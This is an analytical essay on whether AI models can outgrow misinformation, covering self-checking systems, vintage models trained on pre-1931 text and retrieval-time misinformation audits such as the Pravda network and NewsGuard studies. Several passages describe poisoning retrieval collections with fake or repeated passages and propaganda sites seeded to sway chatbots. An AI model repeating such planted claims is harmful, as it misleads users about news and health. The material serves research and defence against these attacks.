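An old corpus can contain measurements that count against a theory all its authors accept. Astronomers recorded for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that Einstein's general relativity later produced that number without being adjusted to fit it. A curator who wants to help a learner find errors in accepted theories should keep data tables and reports of odd results, even though they lack the educational style that many filters favour.

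### What external checks add

A system can learn a great deal without a good corpus when something outside the corpus can check every result, as the rules do in a game. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games. It started with only the rules, played against itself and adjusted its parameters to favor winning play. After three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed earlier champion programs.

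Zhang and colleagues' third model stopped at a chess rating of about 1500 because it could learn only what people had played. AlphaZero could try a move that every human thought was bad and find out whether it won. In principle, a model that began with thousands of bad human games could correct itself in the same way. But computers can easily play millions of chess games and score each one without error, and very few other subjects allow this kind of testing.

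In mathematics, a capable system can come close to outgrowing a poor starting corpus. According to IO+, Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that its systems had solved nine open problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that were 56 years old. A language model proposed the arguments, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, tested each step. A false belief from the web could waste such a system's time, but Lean would reject any invalid proof that resulted. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked.

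AI models' answers have begun to reveal mistakes by the physicists who test them. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 unpublished research problems physicists gave it. The physicists initially marked several of its correct answers as wrong, then found mistakes in their own solutions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a team including Yale researchers reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers on physics tests and attributed only 12 to a genuine physics error by the model. Filtering training text against those answer keys would have removed correct physics.

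These results show that a model can be right when its reference answers are wrong. But the 50 problems tested known methods, so a model could solve all of them without contradicting anything in a textbook. A new theory about nature also needs new observations. Science 2.0 points out that a theory can be mathematically consistent but describe a universe other than ours. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with extensive use of GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that it reproduces known results, but several rival theories might do the same, and no experiment can yet distinguish between them.

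Some laboratories now let models collect data themselves, which gives them evidence from outside their starting corpus. At Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and records what happens. The News International reports that one night of this can match a week of human work.

### Subjects without a quick check

Much misinformation concerns questions that no program or overnight experiment can settle. In the first hours after an explosion, there may be a few videos and a hundred reports copied from one another. People ask about the cause that evening, but an investigation may settle it only months later.

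Some historical claims can be checked. Handwriting settled who made the sketchbook, and archives can usually show when two governments signed a treaty. It is much harder to establish whether one of those governments negotiated in good faith, because its officials may have destroyed letters or lied in their diaries, and nobody can rerun the negotiations. A model can compare sources on such a question and look for contradictions, but it may never get an independent observation that favors one answer by even 2 to 1.

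Medicine has excellent ways to check claims, but many are slow. A trial of whether a diet prevents heart disease can take years and thousands of volunteers. A model can't run that trial while answering a question, so it depends on what people have already published.

Progress on checkable problems may therefore be weak evidence that a model can overcome misinformation in its corpus. A developer can reward a model for every correct proof but has no such score for its account of last night's riot. The model could become better at mathematics than any living mathematician while its account of the riot remained only as reliable as its corpus.

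### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to test whether a model can outgrow a shared false theory is to train it on text from a time when everybody believed the theory. Researchers call these vintage models. Telling a modern model to forget what came later is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, it does not reliably remove that knowledge.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The paper also compares several vintage models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with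 an easy and a hard version, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The vintage models lose some points because the questions assume modern knowledge. Even allowing for that, they are weak, so if one fails to invent quantum theory, that is very little evidence of what a strong model could do.

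Poor scans are one reason for the weakness. Levine and colleagues compared training on machine-read pages and on human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, the machine-read text gave only 30% of the performance of the transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. More accurate modern scanning software tended to insert modern facts, which would defeat the purpose.

Levine and colleagues tested talkie and other vintage models on programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on web text did far better, though the vintage models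 improved slowly with size. The vintage models learned a little beyond their corpus, but the task didn't require them to reject anything the corpus claims.

### Leaks from the future

A vintage model can appear to make a discovery when its training data accidentally includes the answer. This can happen because old books often contain modern introductions and archives sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

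Later training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, which left one version with a habit of answering in lists. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such influence by allowing only answers whose words came from the historical source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

Researchers look for leaks of post-cutoff text by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of historical events. Luo and colleagues found that vintage models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, whereas a modern model showed little change. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, gives a reason for caution in interpreting such drops. The model's probabilities began to fall before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate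 that part of the corpus end in 1820. Probabilities also fell in models of older text that had no 1840 cutoff.

An average over thousands of events could also miss a small leak. A few stray pages on relativity would barely change the average, but they could invalidate a test of whether the model had discovered relativity.

### GPT-1900 and the contradictions

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 project comes closest to testing whether a model can recognize that a theory it learned is false. Hla trained a 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, trained it further on physics texts, and then used reinforcement learning. The model receives observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain them.

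The model's web page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, gives this version a physics score of 0.58 and names a later one, v11, as the best. The score is hard to interpret because the page gives neither the scale nor the score before reinforcement learning. The page also says the published version comes from the point in training where the model scored highest on the evaluation, and choosing a version this way tends to exaggerate how good it is.

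The prompt and the reward pose larger problems for treating the result as a discovery. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of measurements and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories. A prompt that presents the photoelectric effect as a contradiction already identifies one of them. The reward may provide further hints, because someone who knows modern physics had to decide what counts as good reasoning. If answers that sound more like quantum theory get higher marks, training can push the model toward quantum theory even if no modern text has leaked into the corpus.

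The cutoff date also matters. Hla's related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text up to 1905, which includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron. The last five years of that text contain parts of the theories that replaced the old physics.

Hla could instead give the model some results from an experiment and reward it for predicting the rest. This reward would be better because it would not depend on modern theory. If the model then gave up a nineteenth-century assumption because doing so improved its predictions, that would be much stronger evidence.

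### Could a model find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test, which is to train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he described this as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all human cognitive abilities. *The Einstein Test*, by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar test for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

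In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) doubts that language models can pass. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that such systems improve by reducing the gap between prediction and observation, and that Newton's theory of gravity left almost no gap to reduce. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that optimized only for fit would probably have added the planet too.

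Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's starting assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that they didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. It took them two more years to recover. But Zahavy thinks language models can't invent the assumptions, which Einstein did by imagining physical situations such as falling freely.

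This argument is weaker than its title suggests. Zahavy himself says Einstein was motivated by a conflict between two theories, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance and electromagnetism worked through fields. Both theories were already in books, and Zahavy agrees that a model could plausibly find such conflicts. He is right that finding a conflict is easier than resolving it, but he offers no experiment showing that models can't do both.

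The test may also be easier than it looks, because a 1911 corpus would include special relativity, from 1905, and Einstein's 1907 idea that acceleration mimics gravity. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the test is too hard, because matching Einstein would be a sign of superintelligence, not ordinary human ability. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says he was a straight-A student who became an average researcher, partly because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks tests should measure whether models can challenge their own training data.

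Rejecting most misinformation doesn't require a new theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy distinguishes between choosing the best of several known explanations, which he thinks language models can do, and inventing one that nobody has put into words. With misinformation, somebody has usually written down the true claim already, and the model has to recognise it among many more pages that contradict it.

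Ulcers would make a more useful test than gravity. Researchers could train a model on medical text up to 1984, when the bacterial theory was new and the stress theory still dominated. They could then give it results from biopsies and drug trials, without mentioning either theory, and measure how many results it takes before the model recommends antibiotics.

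## False claims met after training, through web search

In the ulcer test, researchers would give the model reliable new evidence. Most assistants now look for new evidence by searching the web, and some of the pages they find are wrong. In this process, called retrieval, the assistant turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies text from the top few into the prompt. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the copied text.

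Curating the training corpus doesn't keep false pages out of web search results. Many of these pages didn't exist when the developers built the corpus, and others come from sites that the curators rejected. A false page does less lasting damage than a false claim absorbed in training, because retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. The page affects an answer only if the search engine returns it, so it stops affecting new answers once the engine drops it.

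### Why a few pages are enough

During pretraining, a model learns from a hundred false pages about a drug along with every accurate page about it, but an assistant searching the web reads only a few pages near the top of the search results. If it reads five pages and three of them contain the same false claim, the number of accurate pages ranked lower hardly matters.

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2023) showed this with systems simpler than today's assistants in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*. The systems answered each question from the five best matches in a collection of a million Wikipedia passages. The best system gave exactly the right answer to 62.3% of questions. This fell to 58.2% when the researchers added about 2,000 fake passages written by paid online workers, and to 29.5% when they instead added about 10,000 passages, only 1% of the collection,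 in which a model had replaced the answers to the test questions.

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar experiment, in which fake passages written by GPT-3.5 made up at most 0.1% of the collection. Restating the false answer in ten different ways did more damage than adding longer, more realistic articles, and cut one system's accuracy on Covid-19 news from 29.0% to 9.1%. The systems in both studies had been trained to find answers in clean text, which did little to prepare them for false passages. Newer models have more knowledge to compare a passage with.

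### One false passage, or two that disagree

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use that knowledge. Its benchmark, MISBENCH, has 431,113 questions and more than 10 million generated passages. Each false passage gets a fact wrong, describes a change at a future date, or confuses the subject with something else of the same name. Each kind comes in six styles, such as an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog post. Some questions depend on a single fact and others on a chain of facts.

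The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly without help and asked them again with one false passage in the prompt. Every model kept its correct answer less than 20% of the time. Larger models were not clearly better at resisting wrong facts or confused identities. But when the prompt also contained an accurate passage, the models generally favoured it, and larger models did so more strongly.

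An assistant is safer when its search returns pages that disagree. It is most at risk in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, because every page it reads may make the same false claim.

Text that resembled an encyclopedia or a scientific reference was the most misleading for questions about single facts, while news reports and confident prose were the most misleading for questions about chains of facts. A developer who ranks pages by how scholarly they sound would favour the first kind.

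Peng and colleagues also asked models whether a passage was misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 91.4% of the passages with a single wrong fact when it could give the right answer itself, and 88.2% when it couldn't. These scores are hard to interpret because every passage was false, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Qwen2.5 scored 73% with 3 billion parameters and 14% with 7 billion, probably only because the smaller version answered "yes" more readily.

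To improve detection, the researchers had a model look up the subject on Wikipedia, write its own passage about it, and decide whether that passage or the one being checked was more likely to be misinformation. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 18.2% to 70.7%, compared with 23.2% when it only read the Wikipedia description. But Qwen2.5 7B reached only 41.3%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The method also needs a reliable article on the subject, which may not exist in a data void.

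### Which source a model follows

When two pages disagree, the model can also consider who published them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 open models, using pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to an invented source. The models had no prior knowledge of the subjects, so only the source could make one table more believable.

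The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, without sources).

If a model gives a date a 50% probability without sources, and 60% when a government registry supports it and a social media account contradicts it, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They had evidently learned something about source reliability in training, though they could apply it only to the type of source.

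When the prompt contained the same social media account's table twice, the ranking reversed and every model favoured that table over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Two tables from different accounts shifted the preference by 34 points, but a single table that named both accounts shifted it by only 6. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. This is the copied-guidebook problem again, and it may also explain why restating a false answer ten times worked so well in 2023.

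Instructions to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in Gemma 3 4B by 78% when a government agency disagreed with a social media account.

In these tests, the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so assistants that reason about their sources may do better. Schuster and colleagues also tried adding the option "Can't be answered". When the sources weren't named, nothing in the prompt could settle the question, yet nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20% or less.

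### The Pravda network and the data-void reply

The best-known attempt to influence assistants is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the network had more than 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Investigators think its main purpose is to get its claims into AI systems rather than to attract human readers, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The TildeOpen developers excluded the network's domains from their training data, but an assistant built on the model could still find the sites through a search engine.

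In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of these used the links to support a false claim.

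The type of prompt made a large difference:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five about obscure details in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming, because if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to all three kinds of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to part of this criticism by offering researchers examples of its prompts on request.

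The study is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions rarely see these sites. It is weaker evidence against deliberate influence, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them. The researchers accept that a campaign could also target voids on purpose. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, so the two sides disagree more about how often chatbots fail than about why they fail.

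A subject can also be a data void in one language and not in another. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), NewsGuard's audit in seven languages, found that chatbots gave a false answer or no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. Retrieval can sometimes help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking article that existed only in Turkish (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

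### Why the audits disagree

Audits disagree partly because they count failures differently. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 Russian false narratives and collected 570 answers. According to figures reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 answers stated the false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 debunked it. NewsGuard published a failure rate of 32%, which includes the answers with disclaimers. Excluding those answers would lower the rate to 27%. Adding refusals to the published count, as NewsGuard does in some later reports, would raise it to 57%.

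The treatment of refusals also changes how to interpret NewsGuard's most quoted result. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained web search, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The remaining responses, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, debunked the claim. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share therefore rose from 26% to 35%. Web search, or something else that changed that year, probably made the answers less reliable, but by much less than the near doubling in the headline.

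The rate also varies with the news. NewsGuard (2025) gave the chatbots a 40% fail rate for June 2025, counting both false answers and refusals. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 25% a month later. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the drop. Individual chatbots' scores are even less certain. In August 2025, they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. All the published scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each is based on about 30 answers, so a single answer would change a score by more than three percentage points.

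More recent tests still give very different results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the false story was true. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the story in about three-quarters of the 180 answers, failed to challenge it at all in only 12, and mixed correction with error in the rest, a little under a fifth.

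Other researchers have tested different sets of claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint by Morgan Wack (University of Zurich) and others, covers 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that looked for factual errors of any kind.

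| Test | Date | Sample | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Support for a Kremlin-linked claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots | Repetition of a false news claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 claims | Repetition of a false news claim | Over 28% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 chatbots, over 3,100 questions on many subjects | Any factual error in answers about elections | Nearly 36% |
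| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | No challenge to the false story | 7% |
| Wack and others | Preprint | 4 models, 2,268 answers | Repetition of a fabricated story | 3% |

The last two rows look reassuring partly because they count only the worst answers. About a quarter of the answers in NPR's test did not clearly debunk the claim, and in Wack's study another 16% left the reader unable to tell whether the story was true. The way researchers reach a model can also affect the result. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested Gemini through Google's interface for programmers. After Full Fact contacted Google about the errors, the same claims were "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website.

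NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure only when every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. That happened in 18 of 120 searches (15%), and the chatbots failed less than half as often. But one of the four search engines was the Russian engine Yandex, which may have raised the average. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links. So retrieval doesn't have to leave users worse off than a search engine would, but the result depends on the model and the product around it.

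### Choosing which sites an assistant may read

For an assistant with web search, curation means choosing which sites it may retrieve. A developer can block known bad sites, allow only approved ones, or rank some above others. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest answering questions about current events from a set of trusted news outlets, which they think developers should ideally pay. They also suggest flagging subjects that only little-known sites discuss.

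Blocking websites is easy, but propagandists can move to other sites. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. A filter based on a page's content instead of its address could catch both. *SWARM* (2026) provides 2,183 search results in nine languages for training such filters, which human annotators labelled by whether they support one of 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. A filter trained on those labels may still miss new narratives.

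Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, can mislead an assistant without any hostile campaign. An assistant that cites it relies on another model's account, which may contain errors that both models absorbed from the same web pages. The citation would then look like independent support, even though the error came from the same pages. A curator could block the whole site and lose its accurate articles, or have the assistant follow the site's references to the original sources. Both options require deciding who counts as an authority, which is itself disputed.

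A model has to use judgement on claims and sites that nobody has listed. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. A fixed list can't provide that kind of reasoning. But Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, so bad pages may still have influenced it.

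A good corpus can also improve this kind of judgement. In Wack's study, models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They tended to use the fact-checkers' vocabulary when the corrections had appeared in time for training. The corrections may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which reliable reporters may also cover more. Still, the result adds to the case for including fact-checks in the training corpus, even if the assistant can search for them later.

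### A settled medical question and a breaking story

Curation is the better first defence when a user asks, for example, whether antibiotics can cure a stomach ulcer caused by bacteria. Doctors have agreed for decades that they can, and a short list of health services and medical reviews would cover the question. Restricting the search to those sites loses little and keeps out pages that sell herbal cures. The model has probably learned the right answer in training, but Peng and colleagues' results show that this may not be enough if it reads a single false page.

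Suppose a user asks who caused an explosion that happened an hour ago. Trusted outlets may not have published anything yet. NewsGuard attributed the chatbots' poor results in June 2025 to false claims about fast-moving events spreading before accurate reports appeared. An approved list of outlets would keep out most of the rumours, but it couldn't supply an answer. Official sources aren't a safe substitute, because a government may have caused the explosion or have a reason to blame someone else.

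NPR's results don't show how well judgement works in that first hour. All the chatbots correctly rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had shelled in June. But the test took place in mid-July. By then, NewsGuard had written a fact-check, and the chatbots could find better pages.

Before such pages exist, a careful assistant should tell the user what witnesses and officials have claimed and that nobody has yet established the cause. The models in Schuster and colleagues' tests rarely answered this way, and developers have little incentive to encourage it if audits count every non-answer as a failure. Auditors testing models on breaking news could instead ask the same question after one hour, one day and one week, and give credit for "not yet known" until reliable evidence appears.
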